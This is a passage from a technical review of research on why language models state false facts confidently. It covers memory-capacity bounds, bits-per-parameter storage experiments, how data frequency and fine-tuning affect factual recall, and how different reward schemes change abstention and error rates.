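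Here $\mu_K(x)$ is the share of facts that get confidence $x$, and $\mu_N(x)$ is the share of false claims that get it. The KL divergence measures how much more common the facts' scores are among facts than among false claims. If every fact and one in 32 false claims get a score of 0.97, that score is 32 times as common among facts, and the divergence is $\log_2 32 = 5$ bits. If facts and false claims get each score equally often, the divergence is zero, and a model that can't tell them apart needs no memory. Guo and Li also prove that some membership tester comes arbitrarily close to the bound.

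The best pattern of scores depends on how training penalises errors. Guo and Li use log-loss, the two-outcome version of cross-entropy. A confidence of $x$ costs $-\log_2 x$ if the claim is a fact and $-\log_2(1-x)$ if it is false. For a memory of $b$ bits per fact, they prove that only one pattern is optimal. Every fact gets the same confidence, $x^*$. A fraction $q^*$ of the false claims also gets $x^*$, and all other false claims get zero. The fraction depends only on the memory:

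$$q^* = 2^{-b}.$$

For example, with one million facts among one billion plausible claims and 5 bits of memory per fact, $q^*$ is 1/32, or about 3%. The model then assigns about 31 million false claims the same confidence as the million true ones.

Forgetting does much worse under this loss. With the same 5 million bits, a model could store slightly less than half of the facts exactly, but it couldn't tell the rest from false claims and would have to give them all the same score. If the loss gives facts as a group the same weight as false claims as a group, the best score is about 0.34, and the average loss is 0.70 bits. The model that accepts all the facts along with 31 million false claims does best by giving every claim it accepts a score of 0.97, and its average loss is only 0.10 bits. It loses about 5 bits on each false claim it accepts, but it accepts only one in 32. The forgetful model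 loses about 1.5 bits on each forgotten fact and 0.6 bits on every false claim.

### Why a confidence threshold does not remove the errors

With the optimal scores, letting the model assert only claims above some confidence threshold can't separate the facts from the false claims. A threshold below 0.97 lets through all the facts and all 31 million false claims, and a threshold above 0.97 blocks everything.

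A model with less tidy scores can trade one error for the other. Guo is also an author of a follow-up, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, which gives a minimum for the share of false claims accepted, $\beta$, when the model accepts a share $r$ of the facts. In bits, it is

$$\beta \ge 2^{-(b + h(r))/r}, \qquad h(r) = -r\log_2 r - (1-r)\log_2(1-r).$$

For the million facts at 5 bits each, this gives:

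| Facts accepted | Facts rejected | False claims accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 3.1%, or 31 million |
| 90% | 100,000 | 1.5%, or 15 million |
| 80% | 200,000 | 0.7%, or 7 million |

The rejected facts are over-refusals, cases where the model declines to confirm something it has read. Guo and Li argue that the same trade-off applies to any procedure that ends in accepting or rejecting a claim, even a long chain of checks, if the procedure has no other source of information. Letting the model look things up avoids the limit because it adds memory.

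Eliminating false acceptances takes far more memory. If facts get a score that no false claim gets, the ratio in the KL formula is infinite. Guo and Li conclude that a model can reach zero false acceptances only with unlimited memory per fact or by rejecting everything. This holds in the limit where plausible claims outnumber facts without bound. With a finite number of claims, the memory needed is finite, but it grows with the number of false claims the model has to rule out. Storing the exact set of facts takes $\log_2\binom{u}{n}$ bits, which is about 11.4 bits per fact for a million facts among a billion claims. Each doubling of the number of plausible claims adds about one bit per fact.

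### What size decides and what the loss decides

Guo and Li describe the shared score as high confidence, but its value depends on the loss. The score is 0.97 when the loss gives facts and false claims equal total weight. If the loss instead counts every claim once, false claims outnumber facts by 999 to 1, and the best shared score drops to about 0.03. That score is well calibrated, because about 3% of the claims that receive it are true. But the model would also give this low score to every fact it had learned.

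In this theory, a shortage of memory makes some false claims indistinguishable from facts, and the loss determines whether the model is confident about both or doubtful about both. Confident falsehoods therefore result from limited memory and the training objective together. A larger memory shifts the whole frontier, so the model accepts fewer false claims at every level of recall. The training objective determines where on the frontier the model falls, but no objective can move it beyond the frontier.

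### Tests on random strings and book numbers

Guo and Li tested the predicted scores on small transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. The networks had two layers and 8,767, 15,145 or 33,085 parameters. The facts were 15,145 random strings of 15 letters, and all other 15-letter strings counted as false. In each of 30,000 rounds, a network scored all the facts and an equal number of new false strings. They also varied the weight of the facts in the loss, from a quarter to eight times that of the false strings.

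In every setting, some false strings got scores in the same high range as the facts. The overlap was clearest when the facts' scores were tightly bunched. A low weight on facts spread both sets of scores out. The KL divergence between the two sets was about 12% above the theoretical minimum for the errors the networks made, so ordinary training used memory almost as efficiently as the best possible filter.

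Giving facts more weight in the loss made the networks miss fewer of them but accept many more false strings. It also made the networks store less. In one pair of runs, a network stored 1.81 bits per string when facts and false strings had equal weight, and 1.58 bits when facts had four times the weight. Parameter count alone therefore doesn't determine the tradeoff between these errors, because the loss also affects how much of its memory a network uses. At 1.81 bits per string, even the best possible filter that accepted every fact would accept 29% of false strings.

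The theorem assumes that facts are rare, so Guo and Li also shrank the set of possible strings until 30% of them were true. The networks' scores kept the predicted shape, but the excess over the minimum rose to 40–45%, compared with 12–20% when at most 3% of the strings were true.

In a second set of experiments, Guo and Li froze the 2 billion parameters of Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model, and trained a small add-on, with 104,448 or 208,896 parameters, to recognise 10,000 facts. The facts were either random 13-digit numbers or real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The false ISBNs had real prefixes and valid check digits, so they could not be identified by their form. Across twelve runs, the divergence was 14–22% above the minimum. The results for ISBNs and random numbers fell in the same range, which suggests that pretraining sped up learning but gave the model no lasting advantage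 on ISBNs.

These results support the theorem for networks that learn to judge claims. But Guo and Li supplied the false claims and labelled them as false, whereas ordinary pretraining text has no such labels, and none of the networks had to write an answer. The experiments therefore do not show that chatbots fabricate for this reason.

### Why a large model could run short

Guo and Li argue that a model with hundreds of billions of parameters can run short of memory even at five bits per fact, because grammar, reasoning and other regularities leave much less room for arbitrary facts than the parameter count suggests. Training also tends to discourage pure memorisation. In the Qwen experiments, the add-on stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trained parameter, about a tenth of what the small networks stored. Xu and Guo's follow-up divides what a model stores into rules, facts that no rule implies,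 and traces of which examples were in the training set. With a fixed budget, storing more of one leaves less room for the others.

*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains which things a model would store first. Storing a pattern uses memory once, but it lowers the loss every time the pattern appears in the text. A grammatical rule applies to millions of sentences, while an obscure person's birthday appears in only a few. A model with limited capacity therefore reduces its loss most by learning grammar first, then common facts, then rarer ones, until it runs out of space.

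In Pan and colleagues' mathematical version, the $i$-th most common fact appears with a frequency proportional to $i^{-s}$, where $s$ is greater than 1, and the model can store $C$ bits. They prove that the loss from missing facts shrinks in proportion to $C^{-(s-1)}$ as $C$ grows. They estimate that $s$ is between 1.35 and 1.5 for FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of web pages. At $s = 1.5$, a model would need four times the memory to halve this loss, because each addition to its memory stores rarer facts than the last.

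The theory also predicts that a model of a given size will not learn facts that appear below a certain frequency. To test this, Pan and colleagues trained models on profiles of invented people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. A model with 7.2 million parameters consistently gave false details when a fact appeared fewer than 508 times, no matter how many passes it made through the training data. According to Guo and Li's account of the same experiments, the largest model, with about 253 million parameters, was right about 40% of the time on people who appeared only four times. Pan and colleagues also pretrained models on FineWeb-Edu and tested them on PopQA, a set of questions about subjects ranging from famous to obscure. Small models failed on the rarer facts, some of which larger models got right. This evidence is less direct because Pan and colleagues used the popularity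 of each question's answer as a stand-in for how often the fact appeared in training.

Guo and Li's ideal model keeps some information about every fact, while the model that Pan and colleagues describe keeps none about the rare ones. The theories differ because Guo and Li give every fact equal weight, so nothing in their theory favours some facts over others, whereas Pan and colleagues let frequency vary. A model that stores nothing about a fact still gives an answer. The small model had learned that a profile gives a date of birth, but not which date, so it filled in a wrong one. In Guo and Li's formula, zero bits gives $q^* = 1$, meaning that every date is as credible as the true one.

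### From judging claims to answering questions

Guo and Li's theorem covers only arbitrary facts, which a model cannot infer from a rule. It also assumes a closed world, in which any statement missing from the training data is false. In practice, people also ask models about true facts that are missing from the training data. The once-seen bound concerns these facts, and more memory does not help with them.

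Wang and colleagues put both problems into one formula, for a model that answers questions instead of judging claims. Suppose each question has $K$ equally likely answers, and the model has read the answers to a share $c$ of the questions, with $b$ bits of memory for each answer it has read. Its error, which here includes abstentions, is at least

$$c\,\delta^*(b) + (1 - c)\,\frac{K - 1}{K},$$

where $\delta^*(b)$ is the lowest possible error rate on facts stored with $b$ bits each. For birthdays stored with 5 bits instead of the full 8.5, it is about 31%. If the model has read 80% of the birthdays, it must fail on at least 45% of the questions. About 25 of those points come from birthdays that it has read but stored imperfectly, and the other 20 come from birthdays that it has never read. Extra memory can remove only the 25. Wang and colleagues also taught random facts to Qwen3-8B through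 small trainable add-ons. With an add-on of fixed size, errors on the facts it had been taught rose as the number of facts grew, and larger add-ons could take more facts before this happened.

Answering questions also calls for a different use of memory. At 5 bits per birthday, Guo and Li's ideal judge would rate about 11 wrong dates for each person as credible as the right one, so if it had to name a date, it would be right about 9% of the time. A memory designed for answering could use the same 5 bits to get 69% of the birthdays right. The other 31% of its answers would be wrong, with nothing to distinguish them from the right ones.

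A memory designed for answering could also forget some birthdays completely and abstain on them. With 5 bits per person on average, it could store 59% of the birthdays exactly, as long as it could tell from a name whether it had stored that person's date, for instance by keeping everyone in the first part of the alphabet. If it kept the most famous people instead, it would also have to record who they were, which takes about one more bit per person and leaves room for only 47% of the birthdays.

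Under right-or-wrong grading, the guessing memory would score 69 points and the one that abstains would score 47. If a point were deducted for each wrong answer, the guessing memory would score 38 and the one that abstains would still score 47.

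## Experiments that measure how many facts a network can store

The calculations about birthdays assume a memory of a given number of bits, so applying them to a language model requires knowing how many bits its parameters hold. That number can't be calculated from the benchmark scores of released models. On a benchmark of world knowledge, Meta's LLaMA-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, scored 63.6%, and LLaMA-7B scored 48.9%. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li note in *Physics of Language Models* that this does not mean the larger model stores only 1.3 times as much. The score also depends on which facts the benchmark asks about and how often each one appeared in training.

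Researchers avoid this problem by training networks from scratch on invented facts. If a network reliably gives invented people's birthdays, it must have stored them. The researchers also know how many bits the facts contain and how often each one appeared in training. They can change the network's size while keeping everything else the same.

### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li created up to 20 million fictional people. Each person has a name drawn from 160 million possible names, and a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer picked at random. A program turns these into a short biography by choosing one of 50 sentence patterns for each attribute and shuffling the sentences, so a person who appears 1,000 times is described in about 1,000 different wordings.

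The number of stored bits comes from the network's loss, added up over only the words that carry facts. How well the network predicts the rest of each sentence doesn't count. With the losses in bits, the formula is

$$\text{bits per person} = (\log_2 N_0 - \ell_{\text{name}}) + (\log_2 S_0 - \ell_{\text{value}}),$$

where $N_0$ is the number of possible names and $S_0$ is the number of possible combinations of attributes. The two $\ell$ terms are the losses that remain on the name and on the attributes after training. Each bracket is therefore the uncertainty that training has removed.

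Suppose there are a million people. A perfect network gives each of their names a probability of one in a million, which is a loss of 19.9 bits. Choosing uniformly from all 160 million possible names would give a loss of 27.3 bits, so the network has stored about 7.3 bits per name. It also has no loss on the attributes, which contain 47.6 bits per person. The total is about 55 bits per person, or 55 million bits overall. A network that achieved this with 27.5 million parameters would store 2 bits per parameter. Partial knowledge also counts, so a network that stored only the month of someone's birth would be credited with $\log_2 12$, or 3.6 bits, although it would usually give the wrong day.

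Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, to reach the same losses on random facts, a network needs at least as much memory as this formula gives, apart from small correction terms. The proof extends the counting argument to networks that recall facts imperfectly.

The experiments used networks of the GPT-2 design with between 1 million and 0.5 billion parameters. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best networks stored between 2 and 2.3 bits per parameter, and networks given at most 1.8 bits of facts per parameter learned nearly all of them. After 100 exposures, the best networks stored only about 1 bit per parameter. Depth and width made little difference. Removing the feed-forward layers, where many researchers think facts are stored, had no effect on capacity after 1,000 exposures but cut it by a factor of more than 1.5 after 100.

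The networks could also answer questions about the facts they had stored. Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, such as when a person was born, and then asked about the other half. The networks answered correctly about most of the facts they had stored, and only those at their storage limit lost accuracy, by a factor of about 1.2. This depended on the varied wording, since without it networks can store facts that they fail to recall.

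### Number formats, experts and junk

A computer can store each parameter with more or less precision. Allen-Zhu and Li trained their networks with 16-bit numbers and then rounded the parameters to 8 bits, which barely reduced capacity. Rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. They suggest that a good 4-bit model may need to be trained with the rounding included. Two models with the same parameter count can therefore differ almost threefold in how much they store.

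Many large models are mixtures of experts, which contain many alternative blocks and send each token through only a few of them. Allen-Zhu and Li tested such networks with 32 experts in each layer, which used 8.8% of their parameters on any one token. Capacity per parameter, counting all the parameters, was lower than in ordinary networks by a factor of 1.3 at 1,000 exposures and 1.5 at 100. It would have been lower by a factor of about 11 if only the parameters in use counted. The total parameter count therefore matters far more for storing facts than the number used on each token.

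The quality of the surrounding text had a much larger effect. In another experiment, one eighth of the training text described the people of interest, and the rest was junk: biographies of 100 million other people, who each appeared too rarely for the network to learn anything about them. At 100 exposures, the network stored 20 times less about the people of interest than a network trained without the junk. More repetition made up most of the loss. At 1,000 exposures, the network stored only 1.3 times less than the network trained without junk did at 100.

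When the junk instead repeated the biographies of the same 1,000 people, it did no harm. Allen-Zhu and Li also tried putting a special token in front of every useful biography, much as a developer might put "wikipedia.org" in front of Wikipedia articles. This cut the loss in storage capacity at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, although they gave the network no information about what the token meant.

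### Why other experiments give other numbers

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. They count a text as memorised to the extent that the model makes it possible to describe the text in fewer bits. They then subtract whatever a reference model could predict from general knowledge. A model that completes "2 + 2 =" correctly may have learned to add, so the right answer doesn't show that it memorised that line.

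To rule out general knowledge, Morris and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style networks on strings of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a string carries 704 bits. If a trained network's total loss on a string is 100 bits, the network has memorised the other 604. As the number of strings grew, the total memorised rose, then levelled off at 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

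Morris and colleagues' higher figure is consistent with the 2 bits found with biographies. They count every token in a string that always appears in the same form. A network trained on the biographies also has to learn sentence patterns and link a name to a birthday however the text is phrased, but the formula counts neither. Morris and colleagues also repeated each string more often. In a million training steps of 2,048 strings each, every string in a set of 16,000 appeared about 128,000 times, compared with 1,000 times for each biography.

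*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a similar test with random labels. The amount stored again grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, but at only 0.78 bits per parameter, less than a quarter of the rate for random strings.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, counted whole facts instead of bits. Their facts came from a commercial table of millions of real companies, which listed details such as the founding date and the legal representative. They defined a network's capacity as the largest set of facts for which it gave at least 95% of the values exactly. Capacity grew linearly with size. A line fitted to networks with up to 38 million parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary, predicted the capacity of one with 308 million.

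They described the effect of repetition with the formula

$$C = C^* - \alpha\, e^{-\beta E},$$

where $E$ is the number of passes through the data and $C^*$ is the most the network can ever hold. Capacity was close to this limit after about 1,000 passes. When they gave a network 10% more facts than $C^*$, it still couldn't learn them all in 3,000 passes. With fewer than 35 passes, networks could memorise almost nothing to the required accuracy.

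Lu and colleagues found the same straight line with facts from Wikidata. By extending it, they estimated that a model would need about 1,000 billion parameters to memorise all 15 billion Wikidata facts in 100 passes, or about 67 parameters per fact. At the 1 bit per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li found for 100 exposures, 67 parameters would hold 67 bits, but a birthday takes only 8.5. Part of the gap may come from long values, such as registration numbers, and part from the 95% rule, which doesn't count partial knowledge. The estimate is also a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the study had 0.5 billion parameters.

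In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argued that earlier studies had underestimated capacity because they trained too briefly and tuned their settings too little. They looked for the narrowest one-layer network that could memorise a set of random triples, such as (Paris, capital of, France), without error. They allowed up to 40,000 exposures and searched extensively over training settings. The minimum width (how many numbers the network uses to represent each token) grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. About 4,600 parameters, not counting the vocabulary table, were enough for the largest set, which had 49,920 facts.

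Most of the information in the facts must be stored in the vocabulary table, where every person or place in the data has its own row of adjustable numbers. The table contains 99% of this network's parameters. The facts contain about 700,000 bits, or about 150 bits for each of the 4,600 parameters outside the table, far more than a 16-bit or 32-bit number can hold. Counting all parameters, Basareh and colleagues found between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter for their six largest sets, with signs of levelling off. This is much the same figure as in the biography experiments, despite 40 times as many exposures, although the task was different.

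| Experiment | What the network had to memorise | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| *Physics of Language Models*, 1,000 exposures | Biographies in varied wording | 2.0–2.3 at peak |
| *Physics of Language Models*, 100 exposures | Biographies in varied wording | about 1 at peak |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings of tokens | 3.5–3.6 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 |
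| Basareh and colleagues | Random triples | 2.04–2.19 for the largest sets |

### The puzzle of the 7-billion-parameter model

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. Yet LLaMA-7B missed about half of the questions on a world-knowledge benchmark.

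The estimate is rough. Allen-Zhu and Li put Wikipedia at 4.5 billion words and textbooks at no more than 16 billion, assuming 100,000 books of 160,000 words each. They believe these 20.5 billion words contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or less than 0.7 bits per word, but they didn't measure this. Wikidata suggests a much larger total for public facts. If its 15 billion facts averaged 10 bits each, they would take up 150 billion bits, and a model storing 2 bits per parameter would need 75 billion parameters to hold them.

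However, a mistaken estimate is unlikely to be the whole explanation. By the same rule, LLaMA-70B could store 140 billion bits, ten times the estimate for Wikipedia and textbooks, yet it missed more than a third of the questions. Something must be keeping real models from filling their capacity with the facts people ask about.

Models may see most facts too few times to memorise them. A 7-billion-parameter model that saw every fact 100 times would store 7 billion bits, instead of the 14 billion it could store with more repetition, and Lu and colleagues found that models memorised almost nothing accurately in fewer than 35 passes. Many facts in Wikipedia appear in only a few other documents. Lu and colleagues also found that when a network learned two sets of facts one after the other, the second set overwrote much of the first. Rare facts are more likely to be overwritten because a long time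 may pass before they appear again.

Junk in the training data may also limit how many facts a model stores. If the 20-fold reduction carried over to a 7-billion-parameter model, the model would hold about 350 million bits of useful knowledge after 100 exposures, enough for some 7 million of the invented biographies. In that experiment, though, the junk slowed the learning of useful facts rather than filling the network's memory, so further repetition recovered most of the loss.

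Unlike this junk, web text contains a great deal that a network can learn. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that trained networks with the Pythia architecture on a mixture of invented biographies and web pages from FineWeb-Edu. When the share of biographies was fixed, small networks learned almost none of them, but above a certain size, accuracy jumped to more than 60%. The share of biographies had a similar threshold. A network with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing about 1.28 million people when biographies made up 30% of the text, but it reached 80% accuracy when they made up 40%. The researchers also found such thresholds in networks with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

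More training did not remove the threshold. With biographies at 20% of the text, a network with 70 million parameters had been trained on each of 320,000 people about 3,000 times by the end of a long run, but its accuracy was still near zero. Limited capacity can't explain this, because at 2 bits per parameter the network could hold 140 million bits, and the biographies contain about 15 million, at 47.6 bits each.

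### How the training objective allocates memory

Gu and colleagues explain the thresholds much as Pan and colleagues explained why models store common patterns before rare facts: the network uses its limited memory wherever that lowers the average loss the most. Storing one more bit about a fact lowers the loss in proportion to the fact's frequency, $f$. Storing one more bit about web text also lowers the loss, but by less and less as the network grows. Suppose that the best possible loss on web text with memory $M$ is $C + A M^{-\alpha}$. The gain from one more bit is then the slope of this curve, $A\alpha M^{-(\alpha+1)}$, and a fact is worth storing only if its frequency exceeds that gain. The threshold frequency therefore follows

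$$f_{\text{threshold}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}.$$

The formula predicts how quickly the threshold falls as the model grows. Gu and colleagues measured $\alpha$ at about 0.283 for FineWeb-Edu, which gives a predicted exponent of about 1.283. In an experiment in which some invented people appeared far more often than others, they measured an exponent of 1.152. With the measured exponent, doubling a model's size lowers the threshold by a factor of about 2.2, so a fact that needed 1,000 appearances in a given training text would need about 450.

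The theory also explains why repetition made up for most of the damage from junk but couldn't overcome competition from web text. A network gains nothing by storing people who appear at most once, and it needs very little memory for 1,000 people who appear constantly. Web text always has another pattern worth learning, so a small network can fill its memory with that text and still have patterns left to learn that would lower its loss.

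Gu and colleagues tested the theory by removing facts from the training text. The 410-million-parameter network had learned almost none of the 1.28 million biographies. When they kept only 56% of the biographies but gave them the same share of the training text, each remaining person appeared more often, and accuracy rose to about 40%. When they kept 62.5%, accuracy was near zero. For Wikipedia biographies, adding short summaries of the form "name, birth date, occupation" increased the number of facts learned by up to 20 times, again without enlarging the network.

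In this explanation, both model size and the training objective limit accuracy. Even the ideal network in Gu and colleagues' theory, which has minimised its loss as far as its memory allows, leaves out rare facts. A larger network would store more of them, and so would a network of the same size if its training text or its loss gave those facts more weight. But when Gu and colleagues raised the share of biographies to 30%, the 410-million-parameter network lost about 2 percentage points on other tasks and had still learned almost none of the biographies.

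This is probably the best answer to the puzzle of the 7-billion-parameter model. The model could hold 14 billion bits if it learned only facts and each one appeared 1,000 times in training. Real models also need memory for the grammar and other regularities that Guo and Li point to. Less than 0.1% of the training text of OLMo 2, a recent open model, comes from Wikipedia, according to Gu and colleagues. Morris and colleagues found a related shift after switching from random strings to web text. Networks memorised individual passages until their memory was full. With more text than that, they memorised less about each passage and relied more on shared patterns.

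### When facts and false answers appear in training

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tracked networks as they trained on invented biographies and found three phases. A network first learns which values are common, such as which cities are often birthplaces. Its performance then plateaus at the best level possible without knowing anything about specific individuals. It starts to learn who was born where only after this plateau. The length of the plateau is nearly proportional to the number of people, and the same three phases appeared in models of different sizes.

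During the plateau, the network builds the connections it needs to look people up. These connections combine the parts of a name, use the name to retrieve what the network has stored, and pass the relevant attribute on to the word it is about to predict. Much of this happens in attention layers, which let the prediction of one word draw on earlier words. When Zucchet and colleagues trained a new network while forcing it to use the attention patterns of one that had already passed the plateau, the new network had no plateau.

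The plateau was also shorter when a few people appeared very often in the training text, probably because the network could learn the lookup from those people and then use it for everyone else. However, the network learned about the rarest people more slowly. A short training run may therefore end before the network starts learning about individuals, whatever the network's capacity.

As soon as the networks began to learn facts about individuals, they also began to give specific, confident and false answers about people who were not in the training data. Before that, a network predicted the same broad spread of likely birthplaces for everyone, which was the best it could do for a person it had not been trained on.

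The once-seen bound describes a calibrated model, which would keep its probabilities spread out for people it had never seen. One likely reason the networks did not is that all the biographies came from a fixed group of people. Once training had covered everyone in the group, no new names appeared, so the loss no longer penalised overconfidence about unfamiliar people. Training a larger network on the same text would not have penalised it either. This supports the view that lack of memory is not the only source of fabrication, though the networks were small and the result concerns confidence in individual words, not a chatbot's answers.

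### From invented people to web text

These experiments are good evidence that size causes differences in storage, because the experimenters could change size and hold everything else constant. They agree that when the facts are random, equally frequent and repeated often enough, total storage grows roughly in proportion to the total number of parameters. The rate ranges from 0.78 to 3.8 bits per parameter depending on the task, so multiplying a released model's parameter count by 2 bits gives at best a rough ceiling on its factual knowledge. Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tests released models directly with questions about real facts.

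Real facts also overlap, and it is unclear how much memory this saves. Lu and colleagues found that networks needed little memory to store related attributes of one company, such as its type and the code for that type. But a fact and its reverse, such as the name of a company's representative and the name of that person's company, took as much memory as two unrelated facts. The networks also used memory to store the difference between two companies' longitudes, although they could have calculated it. Basareh and colleagues got a similar result for symmetric and derivable facts when they tuned only the learning rate and the batch size, but their networks did save memory on such facts after more thorough tuning. Some of the waste that Lu and colleagues saw may therefore have come from how they trained the networks.

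The frequency of real facts is harder to measure, because a fact can appear in thousands of wordings across billions of documents. Gu and colleagues used Wikipedia page views to approximate it. In the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, larger models could generally answer reliably about less popular subjects, though the rate at which this popularity threshold fell with model size differed between families. They expect the abrupt thresholds to be less distinct in real data, because some facts are harder to learn than others and so have thresholds at different model sizes. A smooth rise in a benchmark score could therefore be the sum of many sudden gains.

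The experiments provide much less evidence about what a model does when it lacks a fact. The biographies contained no examples of anyone saying "I don't know", and the accuracy tests scored whatever value the network produced.

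## Experiments that change what training rewards at a fixed size

The storage experiments varied a network's size and kept its training method the same. To measure the effect of the training signal, researchers instead keep a model's parameter count fixed and change either the example answers it learns from or the way a grader scores its replies. If the signal determines what a model does when it lacks a fact, the error and abstention rates should change a lot. If the signal can also supply missing facts, accuracy should rise as well.

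### Example answers that teach a model to guess

People or other models write the example answers that post-training starts with. Suppose one example gives the birthplace of an obscure politician about whom the model has stored nothing. Training on it may teach the model that birthplace, but it may also teach the habit of naming a place whenever someone asks about an unfamiliar person.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, looked for this habit in PaLM 2-S, a Google model. To find out which facts the model already had, they wrote questions based on facts from Wikidata and collected 170 answers to each, using ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt. They counted a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, as they were for 36% of the questions. They then built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different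 shares of unknown facts, and tested the model on other questions.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and they had done little harm. After 50 passes it had learned all of them and did worse on the test. A simple formula fitted the results well:

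$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u,$$

where $k$ is the share of the fine-tuning set that consists of known facts the model has learned to answer, and $u$ is the same share for unknown facts. Learning unknown facts cost about as much accuracy as learning known ones gained.

Fine-tuning also made the model worse at recalling facts it had learned earlier. Gekhman and colleagues trained one version only on unknown facts and tested it on questions that the original model had answered reliably. It got 96% of them right when training stopped early and 56% after 50 passes through the data. Accuracy also fell on types of question that were not in the fine-tuning set. For example, training on the locations of unknown places could make the model worse at naming a company's founder.

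These versions of the model answered every question, so each correct answer they lost became a wrong one. Gekhman and colleagues then took a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model and replaced the answers to those with "I don't know". The retrained model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, which works out to 36.3% of all test questions right and 22.4% wrong. With the original answers, the model got 43.0% right and 57.0% wrong. The new labels reduced wrong answers by about 35 percentage points and correct ones by about 7.

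In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) propose that when a model can't connect a question to anything it has stored, it can still lower its loss by giving the kind of answer such questions usually have. They call this an intelligent "blind guess". They tested the idea on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions, arranging the fine-tuning data so that the answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. As the test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C.

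They also compared two ways of adding "I don't know" answers to a set of trivia questions. One version put them on unfamiliar questions, and the other put the same number on questions picked at random. The model trained on the first version abstained more as questions became less familiar, while the model trained on the second abstained at much the same rate on everything. Kalai and colleagues predicted a similar failure for abstentions added to pretraining text, which they expected to help only when attached to facts the model lacks.

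Training a model to imitate a stronger one is an extreme case, because the stronger model's answers contain many facts that the weaker one has never stored. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues found that imitation improved models' style and instruction following but fell short on factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Crowd workers who rated the answers had trouble seeing the difference. Gudibande and colleagues suggested strengthening open base models, perhaps with more parameters, better pretraining data or new pretraining methods. Their result supports the view that training on example answers is a poor way to add facts, but it doesn't isolate the effect of size, since more parameters were only one of the remedies they proposed.

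All three studies used models that developers have long since replaced, and practice has changed in response. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta chose Llama 3's fine-tuning examples to match what the model had learned in pretraining. Research on the problem continues. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) proposes a mathematical "forgetting law".

### Three ways to score an answer

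Reinforcement learning gives researchers finer control, because they can keep the questions the same and change only the score. The simplest reward is right-or-wrong:

$$r = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An abstention scores −1, like a mistake. A three-way reward separates the two:

$$r = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ \;\;\,0 & \text{if the model abstains} \\ -1 & \text{if the answer is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

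This is the penalty $t/(1-t)$ from the section on proofs, with $t$ set to 0.5, so answering pays only above 50% confidence.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) compared these two rewards. The model answers each question several times, and training makes the replies that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose one reply abstains and the others are wrong. Under right-or-wrong scoring, they all get −1, so training doesn't make any of them more likely. Under three-way scoring, the abstention gets 0, which is above average, so it becomes more likely. If most of the replies are correct, the average is above 0 and the abstention becomes less likely.

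The earlier experiments by Kang and colleagues show that the score for abstaining strongly affects how a model handles unfamiliar questions. They gave Llama 2 7B +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options had an expected score of −1.75. As questions became less familiar, the model increasingly guessed when abstaining also scored −3, and increasingly abstained when abstaining scored 0.

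A third kind of reward asks the model to answer and state its confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used

$$r = v - (q - v)^2,$$

where $v$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores −0.81, and the same answer given with 10% confidence scores −0.01. Damani and colleagues prove that the model does best by giving its most probable answer and stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is $p$, an honest model expects $p^2$ points, which rises with $p$, so the model gains nothing by choosing a worse answer.

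This last property depends on the formula. If log-loss replaces the squared term, a model with a 50% chance of being right scores higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence than by answering honestly. Damani and colleagues saw this in a toy prediction task, where the model trained with log-loss gave an invalid answer almost every time. They didn't see it when they trained on ordinary questions, so the problem seems to depend on the data.

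Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derived the same reward differently. They started with a score of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and $2t - 1$ for an abstention, so that answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model's confidence exceeds $t$. Averaging this score over all $t$ from 0 to 1 gives $v - (q - v)^2$, so the confidence reward trains a model for every threshold at once.

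### What happened to the three rates

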